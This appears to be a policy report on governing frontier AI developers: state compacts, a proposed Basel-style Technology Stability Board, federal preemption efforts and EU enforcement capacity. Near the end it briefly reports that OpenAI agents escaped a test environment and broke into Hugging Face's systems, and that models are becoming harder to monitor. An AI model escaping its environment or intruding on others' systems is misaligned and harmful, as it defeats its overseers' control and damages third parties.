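| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal threat that states can avert | Weak | The FRONTIER Act as introduced would displace state rules however well the states agreed among themselves |
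| Certification that other states rely on | None | No state examines developers on behalf of the others |
| Commercial demand | Weak | Developers would rather have one federal law than fifty identical state laws |
| Well-drafted text | Fairly strong | Three states have enacted much the same core |
| Low cost of adoption | Mixed | The duties need a statute, but a state would have few companies to supervise |
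| Results to learn from | Weak | California's law has applied for only 11 months |

Most of the weak scores result from the small number of companies involved. Probably no more than about ten American developers meet the states' tests for both computing power and revenue. The commercial code, by contrast, served millions of businesses, many of them too small to hire a lawyer in every state where they traded. Ten large companies can cope with several similar laws. If they want uniformity, lobbying Congress is cheaper than lobbying fifty legislatures.

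Few states host frontier AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Microsoft and Amazon in Washington state. Legislators elsewhere can easily support a frontier law because it would put few local jobs at risk, so competition between states should weaken these rules less than it weakens corporate taxes. But those legislators can also easily leave a bill in committee, because no local industry is asking for it and few constituents would notice its absence.

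The small number of companies also undermines the idea that states can serve as laboratories. When cities adopted smoking rules, each had its own restaurants and smokers, so researchers could compare results. If 20 states passed frontier laws, the same ten developers would respond to all 20 at once, probably with one framework and one set of safeguards, so nobody could tell which law had made the difference.

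Certification could be adapted more easily. Because so many developers are in California, that state could examine their compliance and others could accept its findings, much as they accept a home state's report on an insurer. The obstacle is political, since Republican states would be relying on a California regulator. A review team with members from several states would be easier for them to accept.

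Congress could also copy the 1999 threat by delaying preemption for three years and cancelling it if enough states adopted a common text. A majority of states would be an ambitious target, because 23 more would have to act and most of those have no regulator or existing law to build on, as states did for insurance agents in 1999. Reciprocity would be a more realistic demand. States with frontier laws could agree to accept an incident report filed in any one of them, which would remove most of the duplicated paperwork without requiring a single deadline.

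State attorneys general could move faster still by following the example of the insurance bulletin. Most states already ban deceptive business practices, and an attorney general could issue guidance warning that a developer may break that ban if it publishes a safety framework and then ignores it. Forty attorneys general could sign the same guidance within months. The guidance would not require developers to publish a framework, so it would work only as long as California's law, or a federal one, did.

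## How international boards get their standards into national law

For half a century, bank regulators have written non-binding international rules, and most large economies have adopted most of them. Canada wants to try the same approach with AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who according to The Logic became chair of the Financial Stability Board in 2011, proposed a similar "technology stability board" in September 2026.

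### Two boards with no legal force

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the main standards on how much capital banks must have. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a club of leading economies, set it up in 1974 after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. The Committee now has 45 members, which are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Their heads meet as a separate group, which endorses the Committee's major decisions and appoints its chair for a three-year term, renewable once.

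The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers the whole financial system. G20 leaders created it at their London summit in April 2009. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories, along with EU institutions and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the Basel Committee. They choose a chair from among themselves for a three-year term, renewable once. The current chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. The chair reports to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, as Bailey did in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) before their October meeting in Bangkok.

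The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, hosts both secretariats in Basel, Switzerland. Many of the Basel Committee's staff are on loan from member authorities. The BIS does not supervise commercial banks, so it avoids the AI Office's conflict of interest.

Both bodies decide by consensus, without the AI Board's option of a majority vote when that fails.

The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, so its members commit to put each standard into their own rules by an agreed date and to let other members check the result. FSB members make a similar promise, which the board calls leading by example. Basel standards are minimums, or floors in the terms of the American debate.

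These promises carry weight largely because the officials who agree to a standard in Basel often run the agencies that write the domestic rules. The US Federal Reserve, for example, can adopt a capital rule after public comment without a vote in Congress, while a diplomat who signs a treaty usually has to wait for a legislature to approve it.

Some legislators resent regulators negotiating international standards. In January 2017 Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, wrote to Janet Yellen, the chair of the Federal Reserve, demanding that the Fed stop such negotiations until the new Trump administration had appointed its own officials. He complained of secrecy and a lack of accountability. His complaint had some basis, because by the time regulators publish a draft rule, they have already promised other countries roughly what it will contain.

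The Basel Committee has published grades of its members' banking rules since 2012. A team of specialists from other member authorities compares a country's rules with the Basel text, clause by clause, and estimates how much each difference affects the capital of the country's banks. The country can reply and correct its rules before the team finishes. It then receives one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The method resembles the accreditation of state insurance departments in the US, but a poor grade carries no automatic penalty.

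The FSB also publishes peer reviews, generally without an overall grade. It has occasionally named countries that refused to cooperate, as in 2011, when it listed Libya and Venezuela for not taking part in a review of how supervisors share information.

### The Basel III capital standard

Basel III, the main capital standard adopted after the 2008 crisis, shows how well this works. On 12 September 2010 the governors and heads of supervision agreed to raise the minimum for common equity, the money that shareholders lose first, from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. They also added a buffer of 2.5%. In risk-weighted assets, a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €4.5 billion of common equity, and €7 billion to avoid limits on its dividends.

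G20 leaders endorsed the agreement that November, and the Committee published the full text in December. Members were to start applying it on 1 January 2013 and finish by 2019. Banks lobbied hard against parts of it. According to The Logic, Carney's support for the reforms angered Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase.

Only 11 of the 27 jurisdictions then on the Committee had final rules in force by the start date. The table shows the results for four large members.

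| Jurisdiction | Rules first applied | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | January 2013 | Compliant (June 2014) |
| China | January 2013 | Compliant (September 2013) |
| United States | January 2014 for the largest banks, January 2015 for others | Largely compliant (December 2014) |
| European Union | January 2014 | Materially non-compliant (December 2014) |

The EU's low grade came mainly from two parts of its law. The first exempted many derivatives from a capital charge. For example, if a bank sold an airline a contract to fix its fuel costs, Basel III required the bank to hold capital against the risk that the airline's finances would worsen and reduce the contract's value, but EU law did not. The second let banks using their own risk models hold less capital than Basel required for some loans, including loans to small businesses.

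The grades influenced regulators more than legislatures. China, Switzerland and Brazil all amended their rules during their 2013 reviews and received the top grade. The EU's exemptions were in legislation that the Parliament and the Council had negotiated, so correcting them would have meant renegotiating it. When the EU revised its banking law in 2024, it kept the exemption for derivatives.

Members have been slower to adopt the next round of reforms, which they agreed in December 2017. The Committee postponed the start date from January 2022 to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025, and the UK set its start date for January 2027. The United States had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025.

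Even Canada, which had started on time, stopped partway. One of the reforms sets a floor on how low a bank's own risk models can put its risk-weighted assets, as a percentage of the standard calculation. In February 2025 Canada's bank regulator froze that floor at 67.5%, short of the final 72.5%, partly because other countries were late.

Still, the system has achieved a lot. Large banks in every major economy have much more capital than they had in 2008, and many countries outside the Committee have adopted its standards, partly to gain access to foreign markets. Under a 1991 US law, for example, the Federal Reserve generally considers whether a foreign bank's home authority properly supervises the whole group before letting the bank open a branch.

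The threat of losing market access also helped produce the first Basel capital agreement. In January 1987 the United States and the UK announced a common standard and indicated they would apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Japanese banks could not easily give up their business in New York and London. Japan joined the talks within months, and the whole Basel Committee had an agreement by July 1988.

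### Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board

In June 2026, after a US export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two models, Carney likened dependence on a few AI systems to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. In mid-September he told Bloomberg that a technology stability board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

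The prime minister himself has named the FSB as the model, but his AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a rather different job. On 22 September he said that the board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The FSB does not inspect individual banks. A board that tested models itself would need technical staff, secure computers and access to unreleased systems. The two descriptions could be compatible if national institutes ran the tests and the board set common methods, but neither man seems to have publicly explained how the work would be divided.

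Canada does not appear to have published a charter or a detailed proposal. Most of what would make the comparison useful is still missing.

| Feature | Financial Stability Board | What Carney and Solomon have said |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Authorities from 24 countries and territories, EU institutions and international bodies | No list; Solomon has discussed the idea with G7 ministers |
| Chair | A member, chosen by the others for three years | No details reported |
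| Secretariat | Hosted by the Bank for International Settlements | No details reported |
| Decisions | Consensus | No details reported |
| Powers | Monitors risks, makes recommendations and reviews members | Would evaluate models before release; legal powers unclear |

Carney hinted at possible participants in September, when he said beside French President Emmanuel Macron that the United States, China, France and Canada had to join forces on AI regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. Nearly all the leading developers are based in the United States or China, so a board without those two governments would mostly write rules for companies based outside its member countries.

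Canada has people who could help draft a charter. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists among the council's members the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal for licensed private regulators. The council only advises, and ministers remain responsible for policy.

Support for some kind of international body is wider than support for this one. On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the UN asking its members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has offered to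 work with Canada and the UK on evaluation, verification and early warning.

The clearest endorsement of the Canadian plan comes from outside government, in the open letter that urged the European Council to back full enforcement of the AI Act. The letter also calls for EU support for an international Technology Stability Board "as proposed by Canada", according to Uuk. Its supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

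In August, Bailey warned G20 finance officials that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models and called for safe release "on a global basis", according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. These points are part of the case for a new board, though he is not known to have endorsed one.

The United States is the main obstacle. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that Washington planned to press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. On the day of the 20-country statement, President Trump told the UN that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The FSB started through the G20, but the United States chairs the G20 this year. G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their foreign ministers could not agree on a joint communiqué in October,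 according to The Rio Times' *G20 Talks Done, Miami Summit Is Next Test* (2026).

The prospects look better in 2027, when the UK takes over the G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) sets out a plan to put AI at the top of the presidency's agenda and advance international standards. On 1 December Carney welcomed the plan and said Canada was ready to work with the UK and its G20 partners, the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News reported. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also asked the UK's AI Security Institute to develop international standards with the industry. But the G20 decides by consensus, so a new chair does not remove the American objection.

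In November Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). By 3 December Solomon was saying that "we need to set something up very quickly", but he did not confirm that the board would exist, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). In September he had avoided saying that Canada was leading the effort.

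### Other attempts to agree on rules

Canada's plan competes with efforts by the UN and by the United States and China. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Washington and Beijing have discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents. The channel was still not working in mid-November, and officials were contacting each other directly instead, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems.

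Macron's text is the most detailed of the new ones, and Canada has signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories on 9 November as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Macron later gave totals of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

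The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which might contain testing protocols and benchmarking tools. This work is useful and resembles the early technical work of a standard-setting board, but it lacks the dated commitments and published grades that give the Basel system what force it has.

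The declaration also gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government AI safety and security institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. In December 2025 it took its present name and the UK became its coordinator.

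The network's main outputs are joint tests. In one exercise, led by Singapore and published by the members in June 2025, institutes tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and automated graders needed human checks. Another exercise examined AI agents, which can use software and carry out tasks. The exercises are useful mainly for finding out why two competent teams get different results from the same model. A common standard would be unfair to developers if the same model could pass in Singapore and fail in London.

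The network does not require its members to change their laws. Most of the institutes need developers' cooperation to test a model before release. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand access. The network resembles the technical groups under the Basel Committee, but it has no agency heads above it who can turn its results into rules.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead. A committee of its members negotiated the text from 2022 to 2024 with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the UK and the United States signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them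 by Council of Europe members, but it had none a year after it opened.

The convention does little to bind frontier developers directly. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The official explanatory report says that such measures can be voluntary. A government could therefore join, bind its own agencies, and address the risks from private developers only with voluntary guidance.

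The treaty also exempts national defence and activities that protect national security. It generally leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is a large gap because much of the concern about frontier models is about their training and internal use.

The convention would bind the states that ratify it, but it lets each of them decide what to require of companies. Basel III is not legally binding, but it sets a specific minimum for banks, common equity of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, and the Basel Committee sends teams to check whether national rules match the standard. An AI standard that worked like Basel III would probably change more for developers than the convention would.

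### How well the banking comparison fits

Basel standards are effective partly because supervisors already have great power over banks. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, and losing it would end the business. Banks also depend on central banks for payment accounts and emergency loans. Regulators therefore rarely have to threaten a bank to make it raise more capital.

Frontier developers need no general licence in the United States or the EU, but governments can put pressure on them in other ways. The export ban in June stopped two of Anthropic's models, and the EU can order a company to withdraw a model from its market. Macron wants to go further and make market access conditional on accepting the Paris principles. These measures are exceptional or only proposed, whereas a bank supervisor can apply pressure in private every week.

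The second advantage of banking is that a capital ratio is easy to put in a rule. The ratio directly measures a bank's protection against losses, whereas the computing threshold in AI laws reflects the size of a model rather than how well the developer controls it. No comparable figure exists for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

This difference is real but smaller than it looks. In 2013, 25 years after it first set capital standards, the Basel Committee asked large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans with their own models. The results varied so much that a bank reporting a 10% capital ratio might have reported anything from 8% to 12% with a different model. The Committee responded by limiting banks' use of their models. An AI board could reasonably start with requirements that are easy to compare, such as how an incident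 is defined, how soon it must be reported, and whether an outside auditor has access to the model. Reviewers could grade a national law on those points now.

The third condition, that the members supervise the firms, is only partly met. The AI Office supervises developers, and the FRONTIER Act would give an American official a similar role. That official could agree to a minimum standard abroad and then adopt it at home through the bill's rules on safety frameworks, much as the Federal Reserve does with capital standards. But the United States now has no federal supervisor with those powers, and many of the governments calling for a board have no large developer to supervise.

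The major banks have more home countries than the major AI companies do. The FSB's 2025 list of the banks whose failure would most endanger the world economy had 29 banks from ten countries, including two from Canada. Each of those countries had its own banks to restrain and reasons to want other countries to restrain theirs. Guterres warned that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a few companies.

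Supporters of an AI board can reply that this concentration makes agreement easier. A rule for ten developers needs far fewer inspectors than one for thousands of banks, and a few home governments could agree on it. The 1987 agreement started with only two governments. AI developers have also been more cooperative than bank executives usually were. Several of the leading developers have signed the Paris declaration, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September that the industry should pace its development.

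The reply is right about the cost of supervision but less convincing about agreement, because when only two governments are essential, either can prevent a deal. A bank that ignored Basel rules risked exclusion from New York or London, whereas an AI developer that ignored a standard might gain a lead over those that followed it, particularly if its home government approved.

Cooperation among a few companies also worries their competitors. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September to a few Silicon Valley companies "setting the bar" for everyone else. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that calls to slow down served the companies already ahead. Cohere still signed the Paris declaration two months later, which suggests that smaller developers may accept common rules if they help write them.

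The EU and the UK could try to repeat the 1987 method without the US, by agreeing on a standard and requiring it of any company that sells frontier models in their markets. They would have less leverage than the US and the UK had then. A bank had to be in New York and London to do much of its international business, while an American developer can train and sell its model at home and release it in Europe later or not at all.

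## What stops these bodies from binding frontier developers

US states that want to supervise frontier developers together could form an interstate compact, a binding agreement that each state's legislature enacts as law. No state appears to have proposed one for frontier AI. The Constitution would probably allow a modest compact, so the harder obstacles are federal pressure and the practical advantages developers have over any regulator.

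### An invented audit compact

Suppose California, New York and Illinois create a Frontier Audit Commission with one commissioner from each state and 40 staff. Once a year it examines each large developer's internal test records, checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, and reports to the three attorneys general, who each decide whether to sue. A state can leave at any time by repealing its statute.

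The Constitution's Compact Clause forbids a state to enter "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. But the Supreme Court held in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893) that states need consent only for agreements that increase their political power in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy. The case concerned a boundary that the two states had settled 90 years earlier. The Court also found that Congress had consented to the boundary by relying on it for matters such as court districts and elections.

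A later case is much closer to the invented commission. The Multistate Tax Compact, which took effect in 1967, created a body that audits companies on behalf of several states at once. Congress never consented to it. U.S. Steel and other companies facing audits sued, and in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) the Supreme Court upheld the compact, seven to two. The Court reasoned that the tax commission gave the states no power they lacked on their own, and that each state could reject the commission's rules or withdraw. The companies complained that joint audits made the states more effective against them, but the Court replied that this did not matter because the Compact Clause protects federal power.

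On that reasoning, the three states could probably set up the audit commission without asking Congress, because each could require the same audit separately, as Illinois already does. A different design for the commission would change that conclusion.

| Change to the compact | Does it need the consent of Congress? |
|---|---|
| None (the commission audits and each state decides on penalties) | Probably not |
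| Members must enact any audit standard the commission adopts | Uncertain |
| The commission fines developers itself, and no state may leave for ten years | Quite possibly |
| The commission can block a model's release nationwide | Very probably |
| The EU's AI Office joins as a member | Uncertain, because the clause also covers agreements with foreign powers |

Courts might uphold even the riskier versions, since the Supreme Court has apparently never struck down a compact for lacking Congress's consent. In 2020 a federal court also rejected the first Trump administration's claim that California needed that consent to link its carbon market with Quebec's.

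Congressional consent would still be valuable because it turns an interstate compact into federal law, which removes most objections based on interstate commerce. But Congress normally gives consent through a measure that the president signs, and the current White House wants fewer state AI rules. Without consent, the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, as introduced, would override the compact's audits.

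State attorneys general can already do some of this without a compact. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reported in late September that 43 of them had settled with the laboratory company Labcorp over a data breach. Labcorp agreed to pay about $2.3 million and hire an outside assessor to review how it manages risks from its suppliers. A group of attorneys general could seek a similar outside review of a developer that ignored its safety framework. But this method starts only after a company has probably broken the law.

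In the same week, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for mandatory safety testing, uniform incident reporting and a ban on federal preemption. The coalition is larger than any group of states with frontier laws, but its members left Congress to write the rules and did not propose a joint text.

### Rules that reach into other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden trade too heavily. Courts would almost certainly strike down a compact that charged audit fees only to developers based outside its three member states. A compact that treated every large developer alike would be much safer, especially since California's own companies would undergo most of the audits.

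Developers sometimes argue that a state may not regulate what they do elsewhere. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very cramped pens, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers said the law in effect regulated farms in Iowa. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has effects outside the state.

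The justices disagreed about the older *Pike* test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Six kept the test in some form, and four thought the pork producers had shown enough of a burden to continue their case. A developer could therefore still challenge a state AI law under the test.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made both arguments when it sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that xAI objected to a law that could apply to a system affecting a single Colorado resident, wherever the company built it. After the pork case, that objection looks weak on its own.

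The *Pike* argument is stronger, at least against some laws. A pork producer can keep separate herds for California, but training a separate frontier model for each state would be very expensive for a developer. If Colorado required changes to the model itself, people in every state might get the changed version. The hypothetical compact would burden developers much less, because an audit doesn't alter the model and one joint audit costs a company less than three separate ones. Its drafters would be wise to limit it to models offered to people in the member states, because a model used only inside a Texas laboratory has a weaker connection to Illinois.

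### Compelled disclosure

Frontier AI laws depend on making companies disclose information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually allow a state to make a company disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its product or service, such as the terms of sale. They are more suspicious of laws that make a company express an opinion.

In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked two of the state's reporting requirements on free speech grounds. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned reports by online services on the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court treated these as compelled speech even though they would have gone to the state without being published. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned reports by social media companies on how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

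A developer could liken those reports to the catastrophic-risk assessments that California's SB 53 requires it to summarise. The state would reply that the chance of a model helping someone make a weapon is a fact about a dangerous product, more like a drug's side effects than an opinion on hate speech. The state's argument seems stronger, but a judgement about an unprecedented risk is less clearly factual than the results of a drug trial.

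The audit commission could avoid much of this problem by inspecting records and writing the report itself. It would be checking a factual question, whether a company ran the tests promised in its framework, and the company would not have to state any opinion. The company could still object to handing over trade secrets or demand a chance to challenge a request in court before complying, but these objections would mostly delay an audit rather than prevent it.

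### Executive Order 14365

President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His *Executive Order 14365* (White House, 11 December 2025) cannot cancel a state law, so it directs federal agencies to pressure the states.

- The Justice Department was to form an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make those states ineligible for some federal broadband money.
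- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.

Most of this happened late or not at all. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026, but by late June the Commerce Department had published neither the list nor the funding conditions, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). The communications commission was waiting for the list because its deadline depended on when the list was published.

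The order is a larger threat to laws on discrimination than to frontier laws. Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reports that a leaked draft criticised both California's SB 53 and Colorado's law. The signed order names only Colorado's. However, it also tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, which officials could use to add SB 53 later.

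The task force also has little federal law to rely on. One of its assigned arguments is that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, but no federal regulation sets safety duties for frontier models. Danielle Davis, of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, told Duball that the department would be "using litigation to create" a federal standard that Congress had never passed. This criticism is convincing for frontier rules, though the department could still argue that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce.

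#### Broadband money

The order's funding threat applies to "non-deployment" funds in a $42.5 billion programme that pays for high-speed internet networks. These are broadly the funds not needed to build the networks. A state could have to choose between its AI law and, for example, money for training people to use the internet.

The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and to relate to the programme's purpose. Congress created this programme in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, so a state would have a good case against the condition. Broadband Breakfast reported that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had threatened to sue. In June 2026, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state.

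Other federal grants could put subtler pressure on states. The order directs agencies to consider whether a state that keeps its AI law could receive discretionary funds by promising not to enforce it during the grant period.

#### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement's theory, a developer forced by state law to make a model's truthful answers less accurate would be deceiving its customers, in breach of federal law. A law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal law, Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado had already repealed its law by the time of the vote, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

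The Electronic Privacy Information Center told the FTC in July that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. Federal courts would probably agree that a policy statement alone cannot preempt state law. Judges may read the statement as the agency's opinion, but they decide for themselves whether two laws conflict.

Even if the theory succeeded, it would hardly affect SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because publishing a safety framework or reporting stolen weights does not change what a model tells its users.

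#### How the states reacted

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to AP, and Illinois passed its frontier bill almost unanimously. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the order, saying "we're pretty independent".

White House pressure helped stop Utah's bill, but Republicans in other states have kept pursuing AI legislation. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator who has sponsored rules for chatbots, said she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Her comment is limited evidence that Republicans would resist pressure over frontier laws, because the White House says it will leave child safety laws alone. No Republican state has yet defied the White House over a frontier law.

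### The suits against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or medical care. It had no computing threshold and did not address catastrophic risk, but it was the Justice Department's first target.

xAI filed its suit on 9 April 2026, claiming violations of free speech, equal protection, due process and the limits on state regulation of commerce. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. According to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026), the federal government had never before tried to invalidate a state AI law.

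The Justice Department easily joined the case against Colorado's law because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join certain equal protection cases. The department argued that the law would push companies to treat people differently by race and sex. Frontier laws about incident reports and safety frameworks do not raise that issue, so the department would need the court's permission to join a developer's case, or would have to bring its own. Jung expects it to have a harder time in suits it starts alone.

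Three days after the department joined, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. All the parties had agreed to the pause, and Colorado's attorney general had already decided not to enforce the law before writing detailed rules under it. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The ruling was therefore more modest than Jung suggests by counting it as the task force's first win.

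Colorado's legislature then replaced the law by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and relies mainly on telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The lawsuit probably hurried the legislature, which received the bill four days after the pause began. But legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025, and a working group convened by Polis had spent months rewriting it. The case is therefore poor evidence that a federal lawsuit alone can make a state repeal an AI law.

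The order reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* bars the attorney general from enforcing either the original law or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. Colorado published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

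Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the state adopted final rules on 15 January, xAI would have until 12 February to file. If the judge ruled on 1 June and let the law stand, the attorney general could act only on violations from 16 June onward, so companies would have more than five months in which he could not punish them for breaking it. As written, the order protects every company, although only xAI sued.

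### What the courts have left undecided

By mid-November, the court in the Colorado case had not ruled on the constitutional claims. xAI has also sued Minnesota over a law that bans tools that generate fake nude images of real people and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue after the governor signed the law. xAI appealed the same day. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech.

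In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with a federal statute protecting online platforms and the other on free speech grounds. But no court appears to have ruled on any of the three state frontier laws, the FTC's theory or the broadband condition.

That uncertainty benefits California as long as nobody sues, because a state can enforce its law until a judge stops it. But a smaller state considering its first frontier bill has to budget for a lawsuit against a very rich company, possibly with federal lawyers supporting the company. Joining a compact would at least let it share the legal costs with other states.

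### Staff

The EU has settled its legal authority over frontier developers far more clearly than the states have, but it has few people to use it. The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If ten companies have models in the highest-risk category, the unit has fewer than four people per company to read safety documents, follow new releases, and run any tests. Each company might have hundreds of staff working on the same model.

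The Office can hire independent experts for an evaluation, and it doesn't need to examine every model at once. A unit this size could manage one or two serious investigations but could not repeat every developer's safety tests, so it has to choose which claims to check.

Comparable staff numbers for the states are hard to find. In California, incident reports go to the emergency services agency and the attorney general handles lawsuits, but neither office specialises in testing AI models. New York's new office will start work when the law takes effect in January. These regulators need fewer specialists than the AI Office because their job under state law is mostly to read documents. They would still need some to tell a careful safety framework from an impressive but empty one.

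Pooling staff is the best practical argument for the hypothetical compact. If three states each had a dozen specialists, all three groups would be studying the same ten companies, whereas a shared team of 36 could divide them among its members. The shared team could also offer more interesting work than a small state office, though it would still have trouble matching developers' salaries.

### What regulators learn only from developers

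In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

More than three months after its enforcement powers began, the main European regulator was still asking two leading developers how many incidents they had experienced. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A victim can report an intrusion like that, but the developer holds the records of what its agents were trying to do. If an agent misbehaves within the developer's own network, there may be no outside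 victim to report it.

Developers also supply the information that determines which rules apply to them. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 training operations. An outsider can estimate the computation from the size of the model or data centre, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If a company reported 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually took 1.2 × 10^25, the Commission would have trouble detecting the difference from outside.

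The open letter to the European Council that Uuk summarises similarly argues that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as computing use and test results.

Companies have reasons to answer honestly. The Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information, false statements could lead to trouble with investors, and whistleblowers can expose a lie. These deterrents work better against false statements than against omissions, such as not running a test whose result the company would have to disclose.

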